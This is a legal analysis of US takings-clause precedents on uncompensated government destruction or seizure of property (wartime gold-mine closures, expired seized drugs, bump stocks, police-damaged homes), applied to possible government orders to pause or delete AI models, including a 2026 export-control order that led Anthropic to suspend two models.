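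The government would also have a stronger case if the statute defined which models labs may not own. The judges in the bump-stock litigation stressed that the machine-gun ban was "very specific," according to the Fed Circuit Blog's *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*. A ban on possessing any model that passes a defined test for designing biological weapons would give labs similar notice. If the law only required labs to act responsibly, they could not tell which models they had no right to own, and the government would have trouble arguing that it had limited their title from the start.

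## Gold mines, seized drugs and bump stocks: federal orders that left owners unpaid

The Court of Federal Claims, where an AI lab would normally sue for compensation, must follow the Supreme Court and the Federal Circuit. Between them, those courts have denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government closed in wartime, a wholesaler whose seized drugs expired while the government held them, and gun owners who destroyed their bump stocks on a federal agency's orders. Some of the gun owners' claims have since reopened because the agency's order was unlawful.

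### Gold mines closed to free their miners

In 1942 the United States was running short of copper and of copper miners, many of whom had been drafted or had left for better-paid industries. Officials saw the gold mines as the only remaining source of skilled miners. On October 8 the War Production Board, which rationed industrial supplies, issued Limitation Order L-208. Gold mines that the Board considered nonessential had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop almost all other work within sixty. The Board exempted small mines and let the others do enough maintenance to stay safe and accessible. According to McKinney (2018), gold mining was the only American industry the government ordered to close during the Second World War. The order stayed in force until June 30, 1945.

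Federal officials closed the gold mines because the mines used workers and machines that the war effort needed elsewhere, not because they were dangerous. Kansas, by contrast, closed breweries because its legislature thought alcohol harmed the public. If the government could close the mines without paying, it might not have to prove that an AI lab was dangerous to close it without paying.

The Court of Claims ruled for six mining companies. It ruled against three others because they had not shown they could have kept operating without the order. The Board had already given gold mines the lowest priority for new machinery, so by March 1942 the companies had only the machinery on hand. The government estimated it might owe $30 million to $60 million if the owners won.

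The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton's main reason was that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines. It had no need for the gold. He contrasted the case with *Pewee Coal*, in which the government had to pay because it took possession of a coal mine during the war. He also reasoned that the Board could have closed the gold mines by banning the use of scarce mining equipment, so it did not matter that the Board had ordered them to close instead. This shows that the two orders were equivalent, but not that the government should have been able to issue either one without paying the owners.

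Burton also relied on the war, writing that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant beside the uncompensated loss of life and freedom in war. The owners argued that the order had been irrational, because earlier orders already kept scarce equipment from the gold mines and the Board had no authority to make miners change jobs. Burton answered that L-208 also stopped the mines from using equipment they already had, and that it left the miners free to choose where to work. He admitted that disappointingly few miners had moved to the mines that needed them, but thought the Board had made a reasoned decision. He added in a footnote that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, not compensation.

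Justice Harlan dissented. The Court of Claims had found that the Board's dominant aim was to move the miners, and had deleted a proposed finding that the Board also aimed to save equipment. The government acknowledged that it had no legal power to order civilians to change jobs. Harlan therefore concluded that the government had closed the mines to obtain labor it could not requisition directly, and had "acquired all that it wanted from the mines." He would have treated the order as if the government had seized the mines and left them idle until the end of the war, which would have required it to pay. He thought the right to compensation should not depend on whether officials had formally taken possession.

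Harlan also explained why other wartime restrictions were different. Price and rent controls applied across the country and let owners stay in business, and the wartime ban on alcohol gave sellers more than seven months to sell their stock. Justice Frankfurter dissented separately because he wanted the Court of Claims to decide first whether a 1952 statute had promised the owners payment.

Harlan was right that the owners lost as much as they would have in a seizure, but the law has mostly followed Burton. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court accepted that the government may have to pay for seizing goods when it would not have to for banning their sale. The total-loss rule from *Lucas* might have helped the mine owners, since L-208 left them no profitable use of their mines. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court refused to apply that rule to a temporary ban on building, and L-208 was also temporary.

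*Central Eureka* is therefore the government's best precedent for an order to stop training AI models. During a war, the government might order labs to stop training commercial models so that their chips and engineers would be available for military work. That order would closely resemble L-208 if the government left the chips where they were and let the engineers choose their next jobs. In peacetime, the government could not rely on Burton's comparison of economic losses with the sacrifices of war. Its position would also be weaker if it took the chips for its own use, as it took the coal mine.

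The case gives much less support to an order to delete a model, because the gold stayed in the ground and the owners could go back to mining it in 1945. Even a pause could hurt a lab more than it hurt a mine, because a model, unlike gold, goes out of date. After sitting unused for as long as the mines did, more than two and a half years, a model might be worth almost nothing. The lab could argue this under *Penn Central*, where the size of the loss counts.

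### Drugs held as evidence until they expired

In August 2000 AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, agreed to sell Viagra and two other drugs to a pharmacy in West Virginia for $150,826.26. A few days earlier, federal prosecutors in Alabama had indicted the people who ran the pharmacy for distributing prescription drugs illegally. The pharmacy never finished paying, so AmeriSource still owned the drugs when the government seized them as evidence.

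AmeriSource asked a federal court to order the return of its drugs, which would soon expire, and suggested that prosecutors keep a sample. The prosecutors said they planned to show the jury all of the drugs and assured the court that they would return them before the expiration date. A magistrate judge refused to order the return, partly because AmeriSource could not tell its drugs apart from other wholesalers' stock in the same warehouse. The government kept the drugs through a trial, a successful appeal and guilty pleas. By then the drugs were worthless, and the prosecutors had never introduced them in evidence. AmeriSource won a judgment of $208,070.12 against the pharmacy but could not collect it.

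AmeriSource then sued the United States for a taking and lost. In *AmeriSource Corporation v. United States*, Judge Young (2008) held for the Federal Circuit that when the government seizes and keeps property under the police power, it does not take the property for "public use." It did not matter that the owner was innocent or that the drugs were legal. In an earlier case, *Acadia*, customs officers had held computer fans for four years because they suspected the trademarks were counterfeit. By then the fans were worth only scrap, and the owner got nothing. In *Bennis v. Michigan*, a man had used a car he owned jointly with his wife to meet a prostitute, and the Supreme Court let the state keep the car without paying her for her half.

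Young admitted that the result was unfair and that AmeriSource's argument had considerable force if one read the Clause literally, but he thought precedent had settled the question. He pointed to the war memorials near the courthouse to show that some people have sacrificed more for everyone's liberty, and suggested that Congress might one day compensate owners like AmeriSource. He thought owners' main protection was due process, including the right to ask a court to return seized property.

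The ruling drew immediate criticism. Ilya Somin debated it at length with another law professor, Orin Kerr, and argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cert Petition and Reply Briefs in the AmeriSource Takings Case* that it was important enough for the Supreme Court to review. The Court declined to hear the case.

Young's strongest practical argument was that the courts could not function if owners were free to withhold evidence. This justifies seizing the drugs, but it does not explain why AmeriSource should bear the cost. The government pays for courtrooms and jurors, and it could also pay for evidence it ruins. The protection he described also did little for AmeriSource, which had gone to court in time and received an assurance that the government did not keep. AmeriSource was partly to blame, since it never challenged the magistrate's recommendation.

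More broadly, the rule is close to circular. Young read *Bennis* to mean that the government owes nothing if it acts under any power other than eminent domain. But the government claims to be using another power whenever it denies a taking. The raisin program in *Horne* was a market regulation, and the Supreme Court still held in 2015 that it took the growers' raisins. *Lucas* had already rejected the idea that a regulation's stated purpose is enough to avoid payment. These decisions make it doubtful that the Supreme Court would accept Young's broadest language. But the Federal Circuit has not overruled *AmeriSource*, and the Court of Federal Claims must follow it. Other appeals courts disagree about a similar rule for homes that police wreck.

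The FBI could rely on *AmeriSource* if it seized a lab's servers in a criminal investigation and kept them until the models on them were obsolete. Unlike AmeriSource, the lab could offer prosecutors an exact copy of the files as evidence and ask for the originals back. A judge might agree unless the government showed that the model was too dangerous to return.

Deleting a model is further from the facts of the case, because it does not preserve the model as evidence. Young also distinguished *Lowther*, in which federal agents destroyed a man's guns after a jury acquitted him. Another appeals court held that the agents violated due process because no law allowed them to destroy the guns. After a failed prosecution, the government would need a separate legal basis to delete a model, and could not rely on its original right to hold it as evidence.

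### The 2018 order to destroy bump stocks

The Federal Circuit's police-power rule faced a larger test after a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017. Federal law had banned new machine guns since 1986, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had not treated bump stocks as machine guns. On December 26, 2018, it published a regulation classifying them as machine guns. Owners had until March 26, 2019 to destroy their bump stocks or leave them at an ATF office. The agency offered no compensation, and anyone who kept a bump stock after the deadline risked prosecution.

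Two judges of the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the owners' suits that autumn. Kaplan (2019), in *McCutchen et al v. USA*, and Smith (2019), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. USA*, both relied on the police power. Smith expressed sympathy for the owners but applied precedents that let the government condemn contraband and harmful goods without paying. inversecondemnation, a blog on takings law, accepted that banning bump stocks might be a public good but asked why their owners should bear the whole cost. It complained that Kaplan had not mentioned *Armstrong*.

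In 2021 the Federal Circuit affirmed both dismissals, but on the ground that the machine-gun ban already limited the owners' title. Judge Taranto reasoned, in the opinion quoted by the Fed Circuit Blog, that the owners had no right to keep bump stocks that a valid reading of the ban prohibited. Judge Wallach, who would rather have relied on the police power, worried that this use of *Lucas* might give dangerous weapons protections meant mainly for land.

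If the police power is enough, the government can order an AI lab to delete a sufficiently harmful model without paying for it, even if no earlier law restricted the model. Under Taranto's reasoning, the government has to find a statute that already prohibited the model. Taranto also assumed that the agency had read the statute correctly, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### How *Cargill* reopened the claims

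In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns. The statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger," and a rifle with a bump stock still needs a separate function of the trigger for each shot. The 1986 machine gun ban had therefore never limited owners' title to their bump stocks. Three months later, Smith reopened the *Modern Sportsman* case, which he had dismissed in 2019.

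The government again tried to have the case dismissed. It first argued that the police power still protected the rule, but then withdrew that argument. It also argued that it had not taken anything because the owners had destroyed the bump stocks themselves, an argument inversecondemnation (2025) called "too-clever-by-half." Smith rejected that argument in May 2025. The raisin growers in *Horne* had won even though nobody had physically removed their raisins, because the government had formally demanded the raisins and backed the demand with fines. An order to destroy property or face prosecution was also a formal demand.

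The government also argued that the rule merely explained existing law. If that were true, nearly everyone who owned a bump stock would already have been committing a crime. But in 2018 the agency had assured owners that they had not been breaking the law and that the rule would punish only future possession. Smith held the agency to that assurance and concluded that the rule had created a new obligation.

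In June 2025, a federal judge in Dallas reached the same result on the takings claim in *Lane v. United States* (N.D. Tex.), a proposed class action by a man who had owned three bump stocks. The government had withdrawn its police-power argument in that case too.

The Takings Clause requires the government to pay only for acts it authorized. If officials had no authority to give an order, the owner must instead ask a court to block it or sue to recover money that the government exacted illegally. But in *Darby* (2024), a case about the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Circuit held that an official's unlawful act usually counts as authorized if it falls within the normal scope of the official's duties. The government conceded that the bump-stock rule met that test. In June 2025, the full court refused to rehear *Darby*.

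The largest claim belongs to Slide Fire, which made the bump stocks and held the patents on them. It says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, which would put its loss between about $30 million and $102 million. In June 2026, Smith let the company sue for the bump stocks as a physical taking, and also for the money it had spent destroying them. An ATF agent had allegedly told Slide Fire that the agency would supervise the destruction but would not take the bump stocks, so the company's spending saved the government the same amount. Smith treated that spending as money exacted under an unlawful rule. The Federal Circuit had earlier held that two airlines could bring a similar claim after immigration officials unlawfully made them pay to house and guard asylum seekers.

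Slide Fire also sued over ten patents, a trademark and a copyright that the bump-stock rule had made useless. Smith held that patents are property under the Takings Clause and that the total-loss rule can apply to intangible property, a question the Federal Circuit had left open. The bump-stock rule was in force for only about five years, but he treated the loss as permanent because the agency had meant it to be. inversecondemnation (2026) recommended this part of the opinion. An AI lab could cite the opinion to argue that destroying the value of its weights or trade secrets is a taking even though they are not land.

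In these rulings, the judges decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. They awarded no money, and the Federal Circuit has not reviewed their reasoning. Some of the other owners appealed after Smith ruled in March 2026 that 73,000 of the bump stocks had belonged to Slide Fire rather than to the dealer storing them. The Federal Circuit dismissed that appeal as premature on August 27, 2026, because claims were still pending in the lower court. That left the owners' right to payment undecided more than seven years after they destroyed their bump stocks.

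### Orders to delete and deletion by officials

Smith's reasoning suggests that the government could not avoid a physical taking claim by making a lab delete its own weights. If the lab faced prosecution for keeping them, it would matter little whether an employee or a federal agent erased the files. But the lab would need an actual government order. Slide Fire stopped taking customer orders in May 2018, seven months before the final rule, because it expected a ban. A lab that deleted a model after an official only warned of a coming ban would have trouble showing that the government had required the deletion.

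An order to stop training would not require a lab to surrender or destroy anything, so *Horne* and the bump-stock rulings would give the lab little help, and the government would rely on *Central Eureka*. A lab's claim could be even weaker if the order was directed at somebody else. After the September 11 attacks, the federal government took over airport security, and a company called Huntleigh lost its screening contracts with airlines. The Federal Circuit denied it compensation because the new rules were directed at the airlines' responsibility for security and not at Huntleigh's contracts. If the government barred cloud companies from renting out chips for large training runs, a lab that depended on those chips would probably be denied compensation for the same reason.

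When officials delete the weights, the lab can easily prove what the government did, but the government can more easily invoke exceptions. *Acadia* and *AmeriSource* both involved goods in official hands, and agents who act within hours can claim an emergency more plausibly than an agency that gives the lab ninety days to comply. A deadline also gives the lab time to ask a judge to suspend the order, which may help more than suing afterward. Slide Fire could resume making bump stocks after *Cargill*, but a lab that had deleted its only copies would have to train the model again.

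The bump-stock cases leave open whether the government would have to pay if Congress itself lawfully banned a type of AI model. The lab could not rely on *Cargill*, and the government could bring back the police-power argument it withdrew in 2025. Congress avoided this problem when it banned machine guns in 1986 by letting owners keep those they already lawfully had. According to Smith, it did this partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation. Congress could exempt existing AI models for the same reason, but the exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban if those models were the danger.

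## Homes and shops wrecked by police: the current split between courts

The federal government withdrew its police-power argument in the bump-stock cases, but cities still rely on it when their police wreck a building while pursuing a suspect. The owners usually have no connection to the suspect, and some agree that the police did the right thing and argue only that the public should pay for the damage. Federal appeals courts have ruled against owners for several different reasons, some of which could also apply to the destruction of an AI model.

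### The standoff at Vicki Baker's house

On July 25, 2020, a fugitive named Wesley Little turned up at a house in McKinney, Texas, with a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped. Little had once worked there as a handyman. The owner, Vicki Baker, had recently retired to Montana, and her daughter, Deanna Cook, was preparing the house for sale. Cook had read on Facebook that Little was on the run with a teenager. She let them both in, pretended she had to go to the supermarket, and called her mother, who called the police.

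Little let the girl go, and she told officers that he was hiding in the attic with guns. Little told them he would not go back to prison and planned to shoot it out. Officers launched dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors, and knocked down the backyard fence with an armored vehicle. A drone eventually showed that Little had killed himself. The explosions left Baker's dog blind and deaf, and the operation ruined nearly everything in the house, including a doll collection her mother had left her.

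Baker's insurer refused to cover damage by the police, which most homeowners' policies exclude. The city of McKinney also denied her claim. Before trial the city offered to pay her damages in full, but she refused because it would not promise to treat future owners differently. In June 2022 a federal jury awarded her $44,555.76 for the house and $15,100.83 for her belongings.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed the judgment. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), Judge Higginson rejected the city's main argument that the Takings Clause never applies when officials destroy property under the police power. He pointed out that regulatory takings exist because a city can go too far in using that power. He also noted that the appeals courts that had accepted the city's argument had not looked at history, which the Supreme Court increasingly treats as central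 to interpreting the Clause.

Higginson still ruled for the city, on a narrower ground. He held that it owed nothing because damaging the house had been "objectively necessary" for officers to prevent imminent harm to people in an active emergency. He relied on *Sparhawk*, *Bowditch* and a petition that Congress received after the War of 1812. The commander of the Louisiana militia had cut a levee to stop the British from bringing cannon to New Orleans, and the flood cost a landowner $19,250. In 1822 a congressional committee recommended paying nothing because the damage was a necessary act of war. That recommendation adds little to the cases about wartime destruction, and it came only from a committee.

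Baker had always agreed that the damage was necessary, so the court never examined whether the police could have used less force. Higginson declined to say how far the exception extends beyond her case. He acknowledged that scholars who accept the exception's history tend to think it is unjust to people like Baker, but he thought only the Supreme Court could act on that objection. He also did not decide whether she could recover under the Texas Constitution.

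### Doubts about the history

In February 2024 the Fifth Circuit voted 11 to 6 not to rehear *Baker v. City of McKinney*. Judges Elrod and Oldham dissented. They objected that Judge Higginson had expected Baker to find an old case in which a similar owner won, when the city should have had to prove that an exception existed, and that he had researched the history without hearing either side's views on it.

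They objected mainly that the old privilege protected individuals from lawsuits, whereas Baker was suing a city. Lee makes the same objection about the fire cases.

Elrod and Oldham also showed how far the old judges had stretched necessity. Coke used the example of the burning house to justify letting the king's men dig for saltpetre on private land. The court in *Sparhawk* thought necessity allowed the government to take army supplies without paying. The Takings Clause plainly requires payment for such supplies, and seizures of this kind probably prompted it. If the old principle excused takings that the Clause exists to prevent, courts cannot assume that the principle survived the Clause intact. This is the best part of the dissent, because it uses Higginson's main authority against him.

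They also argued that the Supreme Court had excused payment only when the owner would have lost the property anyway, to a fire or an invading army. Baker's house, they wrote, would have stayed in pristine condition if the police had not intervened. That claim is too confident, because Little was threatening a gunfight and nobody outside knew he would kill himself. Even so, a gunfight might have left most of the house and its contents usable.

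The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. In a separate statement that Justice Gorsuch joined, Justice Sotomayor (2024) wrote in *Baker v. City of McKinney* that the city would certainly have had to pay if it had razed the house to build a park. She added that the public also benefited when the city damaged the house to protect residents from an armed man, but Baker alone bore the cost.

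Sotomayor read *Bowditch* and *Caltex* as suggesting that the government need not pay when the property's destruction is inevitable. The destruction of Baker's property was "necessary, but not inevitable," and the Court had never decided whether the exception covers that situation. She thought more lower-court rulings on the question would help before the justices took it up.

Her distinction would help most AI labs. The government might be able to show that it had to delete a model to prevent an attack, but it could rarely show that the lab was about to lose the model anyway.

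### Thirteen hours at Carlos Pena's print shop

The next major ruling came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. On August 3, 2022, an armed man fleeing from officers entered Carlos Pena's print shop in Los Angeles, threw Pena out the front door and barricaded himself inside. City police and federal marshals surrounded the shop. After a thirteen-hour standoff, a police SWAT team fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof, door and windows. When officers went in, they found the man had escaped.

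Pena estimated the damage to the shop, its equipment and its stock at more than $60,000. His insurer would not pay, the U.S. Marshals Service referred him to the city, and the city did not reply to his claims. He first blamed the fugitive for much of the damage, but in his lawsuit he attributed all of it to the police, and the city did not dispute this on appeal. Like Baker, he agreed that the officers had acted reasonably.

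In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, Judge Bennett (2025) ruled for the city, holding that there is no taking when officers destroy property "while acting reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety." The trial judge had relied on the police power in general, but Bennett declined to decide whether an exception that broad exists.

Later accounts of the ruling sometimes mention only necessity, but the holding also requires officers to act reasonably. Elsewhere in the opinion, Bennett applied both words to the destruction itself. He said he agreed with the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, but his holding does not mention an active emergency or imminent harm to people. A city could therefore argue that the Ninth Circuit's exception also covers dangers that develop more slowly.

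Because of Pena's concessions, the court also did not have to decide what happens when a reasonable measure turns out to have been unnecessary. If the fugitive had slipped out of the shop an hour before the police fired the gas, the officers might still have acted reasonably, because they thought he was inside, but the gas would have protected nobody. In the wildfire cases, judges ask what the crews knew at the time, and the Ninth Circuit would probably do the same.

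Most of Bennett's opinion is about history. He found that governments in the founding era paid for property inconsistently. Massachusetts promised in 1641 to pay for goods it took for public use, but New York laws of 1750 and 1760 paid only for land that the owner had enclosed or improved. Neither he nor Pena could find a founding-era government that accepted a duty to pay for property it had to destroy for public safety. Bennett counted this lack of examples against Pena, but it is weak evidence because lawyers at the time generally thought that owners could not sue the government for compensation at all.

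Bennett also relied on the jurist Vattel's distinction between damage a state does as a deliberate precaution, for which it should pay, and damage it does "through necessity and by mere accident." He put Pena's loss in the second group because the police had to act. That is hard to accept because the officers fired dozens of canisters into the shop on purpose, though they may well have needed to.

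Bennett conceded that some nineteenth-century state courts, including Georgia's in 1849, had required payment for buildings destroyed as firebreaks. Other states' courts had disagreed, and he thought the weight of authority, including *Bowditch* and the footnote in *Lucas*, favored the city.

### The right to enter and make an arrest

Judge Friedland agreed that Pena should lose but did not accept Bennett's reasons. She wrote that *Sparhawk*, *Caltex* and *Pacific Railroad* all concerned wars, and that the court in *Sparhawk* had said only the war justified the seizure. She did not think these cases created a general exception for public safety in peacetime.

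She would have relied instead on a background principle of the common law, which for more than two centuries has let officers force their way into a building to make a lawful arrest. In her view, an owner never had a right to keep them out, so the police had taken nothing from Pena. Judges already know how to apply the limits on this privilege. The officers must reasonably believe that the suspect is on the property, and they may be liable if they cause unnecessary damage. The government also has to prove that the privilege exists, whereas Bennett had counted the lack of historical examples against the owner.

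The Sixth Circuit had adopted this approach a year earlier in *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County*. Police had fired about 35 tear gas canisters into a Tennessee house where a murder suspect was hiding, which belonged to his parents. The court doubted that the police power automatically excuses the government from paying, but it denied the parents compensation because the arrest was lawful and the force reasonable.

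Bennett answered that state law decides what property people own. When California's highest court rejected a similar claim in 1995, it held that the state's own takings clause did not cover damage from law enforcement. It did not say that the owner lacked a property right.

Friedland's approach fits *Lucas* and *Cedar Point* better than Bennett's does, but the old cases she cites protected officers from trespass liability for breaking down doors or searching a house. A right to enter a shop does not obviously include a right to fill it with gas and leave the owner to pay for the ruined stock. Her approach would also do little to help a government that deleted an AI model, unless it damaged the model while arresting somebody, because the privilege covers entry to catch a person.

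### The wrong house in South Bend

In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, were looking for a fugitive, John Parnell Thomas, and wrongly concluded that he had used the internet connection at Amy Hadley's home. According to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026), officers fired 30 tear gas canisters into the house, smashed windows, tore down security cameras and punched holes in the walls. Thomas had never been there. Hadley put the damage at $16,000 or more, and her insurance covered only part of it.

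Her claim failed in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Indiana. That court had held in *Johnson v. Manitowoc County* (2011) that the Takings Clause does not apply when the government damages property under any power other than eminent domain. In that case, police had damaged Johnson's building while searching for evidence against his tenant. Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether the police had the right house or needed to use so much force.

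Other appeals courts would have had to look more closely at what the police did. To deny compensation, the Fifth Circuit must find that the damage was objectively necessary to prevent imminent harm, and it is hard to see how damaging a house that the fugitive, Thomas, had never visited could meet that test. The Ninth Circuit might excuse an honest mistake if the officers had acted reasonably. Under the arrest privilege, the city would have to show that the officers had good reason to think Thomas was inside.

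The Fourth Circuit has said the least about when the government can avoid paying. In *Yawn v. Dorchester County* (2021), a South Carolina county sprayed pesticide from the air to kill mosquitoes that might carry Zika, and the spray killed a couple's bees. The court said that the police power does not automatically exempt the government from paying. The couple lost because the county had neither intended nor foreseen the bees' deaths. Hadley could not have lost for that reason, because officers who fire tear gas through windows expect to break them.

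| Appeals court | Case | When the government need not pay | Would the rule cover the raid on Hadley's house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | *Johnson* (2011), *Hadley* (2025) | Whenever it acts under the police power and not eminent domain | Yes |
| Fourth | *Yawn* (2021) | No automatic exemption, but accidental and unforeseeable damage is not a taking | Probably not |
| Fifth | *Baker* (2023) | When the damage was objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people | Probably not |
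| Sixth | *Slaybaugh* (2024) | When police make a lawful arrest with reasonable force | Only if the entry was lawful and the force reasonable |
| Ninth | *Pena* (2025) | When officers act reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety | Unclear |

The Third and Tenth Circuits have sided with the Seventh, but in unpublished decisions, which carry less weight as precedent. In *Hadley v. City of South Bend Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Hadley's lawyers described the disagreement as direct and acknowledged by the courts. The cities can fairly answer that the owner lost every case in the table, so the choice of rule has mattered less in practice than it might seem.

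### Where the Federal Circuit stands

The Federal Circuit's position matters most to a lab suing the United States, and judges disagree about what it is. Sotomayor grouped the court with the Seventh Circuit because of *AmeriSource*, the case about the expired drugs. Bennett grouped it with the courts that reject an automatic exemption. He cited *Acadia*, the case about the computer fans, in which the Federal Circuit said that a government cannot avoid paying simply by invoking the police power.

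Sotomayor's reading seems closer to how the Federal Circuit decides cases. *AmeriSource* is the later decision, and Bennett himself noted that *Acadia* approved the idea that goods the government properly seizes under the police power are not taken for public use.

In *Bachmann v. United States* (2017), a case about law enforcement damage, the federal government argued that a valid use of the police power is never a taking. The Court of Federal Claims agreed that such damage is not for public use, reasoning that the owner and the public both benefit when the police enforce criminal law.

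A lab in San Francisco could therefore face different rules depending on who destroyed its model. If city or state officers destroyed it, a federal trial court there would apply *Pena*, and the government would have to show that the officers had acted reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety. If federal agents did, the lab would first have to show that *AmeriSource* didn't bar its claim before a court considered whether the deletion was necessary.

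### The case for not paying

Cities worry about where the duty to pay would end. Pena's lawyer accepted that his argument would require a city to pay even for damage police did while rescuing people whom criminals had buried alive. Bennett thought it would also cover an ambulance that sideswipes a parked car and a stray bullet that breaks a shop window. Courts can exclude accidents like these, as *Yawn* shows. But police also break down many doors on purpose, and in 1969 the Supreme Court raised the same concern about officers who do so to stop burglars.

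Cities also argue that officers should not have to think about money when lives are at risk. Bennett agreed that the prospect of paying could interfere with split-second decisions. The story about the London mayor raises the same concern, and the same answer applies, since the city would pay, not the officer. Officers also have more time to think during a thirteen-hour standoff than when making a split-second decision.

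Friedland pointed out that the fugitive chose Pena's shop, whereas *Armstrong* is about the government forcing some people to bear public burdens. This argument has some force, because the police did not pick Pena to bear the cost of catching a criminal. But a city that needs a levee has to pay for the land it builds on, even though it did not choose where the river runs.

The cities' best argument may be that owners have other remedies. Someone whose property the police damage unreasonably can sue under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. That remedy doesn't help owners like Baker and Pena, whom the police harmed while acting properly. McKinney argued that Baker was really seeking negligence-style damages and calling the harm a taking. Bennett suggested that such owners could turn to legislatures, city governments or state constitutions. Such laws can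 limit payment in ways that judges applying the Takings Clause cannot, for example by excluding an owner who sheltered the suspect.

*Public Benefit Private Burden*, a September 2026 study from the Institute for Justice, found that governments often refuse to compensate owners for damage by law enforcement even though they could easily afford it. The Institute is a public-interest law firm that represents owners in these disputes, including Pena, so it has a stake in the answer. Its claim that governments can afford to pay is still plausible, since McKinney was willing to pay Baker in full to end her lawsuit but refused to commit itself to paying the next owner.

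### The Supreme Court's refusals in October 2026

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals of Hadley and Pena, along with *O'Donnell v. City of Chicago*, a parking ticket case that shows how far the Seventh Circuit's rule reaches. Chicago may tow and dispose of a car over as few as two unpaid tickets. It does not have to compensate the owner, hand over any surplus from a sale, or subtract the car's value from what the owner owes.

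Ryan O'Donnell owed about $524 for three tickets. According to a statement by Sotomayor in the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026), the city sold his car for its scrap value of $273. Michael Goree lost his car because a co-signer owed about $560 on a different vehicle, though Goree had no tickets himself.

The City of Chicago's *Respondents' Brief in Opposition* (2026) defended the ordinance as a way to enforce traffic laws. The Seventh Circuit had accepted that argument, relying on its decision against Hadley a few months earlier. A rule that had protected police during a manhunt thus also protected a city that disposed of cars over parking debts, when there was no emergency or danger to anyone. This rule would be much worse for an AI lab than those of the Fifth and Ninth Circuits. If the police power excuses payment whenever the government enforces a law, the government might owe nothing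 for deleting a model over a minor breach of a licensing rule.

Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, had serious concerns about the Seventh Circuit's conclusion. She complained that few courts had explained where a police-power exception comes from, "whether the common law, the Constitution, or elsewhere," as Reason quotes her. The source would affect the exception's scope. If it is the common law, a city has to show that the law traditionally allowed what it did, as South Carolina had to do in *Lucas*. A court might never consider that history if the exception comes from the Constitution's words "public use."

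She still agreed that the Court should wait, because lower courts were working through the dispute and *O'Donnell* was not the best case for settling it. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on who was right, so each appeals court's rule remains in force in its own states. The Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* (2026) lists only two opinions issued in the new term by November 9, neither in a case about damage by police.

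### Bystanders and the makers of a danger

Baker, Pena and Hadley were bystanders who had not brought a fugitive to their property and owned nothing dangerous. A lab both made and owns the model that the government says is dangerous. If courts refuse to compensate a retired woman whose house a kidnapper happened to choose, they are unlikely to compensate a company that built the source of the danger and hoped to profit from it.

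The lab would also find it harder than Baker did to use *Armstrong*. Baker could argue that she alone was paying for everyone's safety, and even the judges who ruled against her saw the unfairness. A lab that made this argument would be told that it was only paying for a risk it had created. Friedland's point about who chose the shop also works against a lab, because the lab, not a stranger, chose to put the model on its servers.

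A lab would be in Pena's position only if someone else had created the danger. For example, criminals might seize control of a data center and use a lab's safe model to attack hospitals, and officers might wipe the servers to stop the attack. The lab would be a victim of the crime, but under *Baker* and *Pena* it would probably still get no compensation if wiping the servers was necessary.

But these cases don't establish that a government can delete a model without showing that it was dangerous. Baker and Pena conceded that the police had to do what they did, and the threat from an armed man in a building was obvious. A lab would contest both points. Outside the Seventh Circuit and the courts that follow it, the government would have to prove the danger and the need for deletion. If the danger lay in the model itself, nuisance law would give the government a better argument than cases about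 owners who had done nothing wrong.

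## AI models already ordered offline or deleted

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its two newest models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had several companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. No court appears to have decided whether the government owed compensation for any of these orders.

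### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. The order applied "until further notice," and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis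 by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed online.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

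### A doubtful legal basis and a disputed danger

Lutnick used an export control procedure that lets the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it needs a license to export something. He cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging technologies provision before (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

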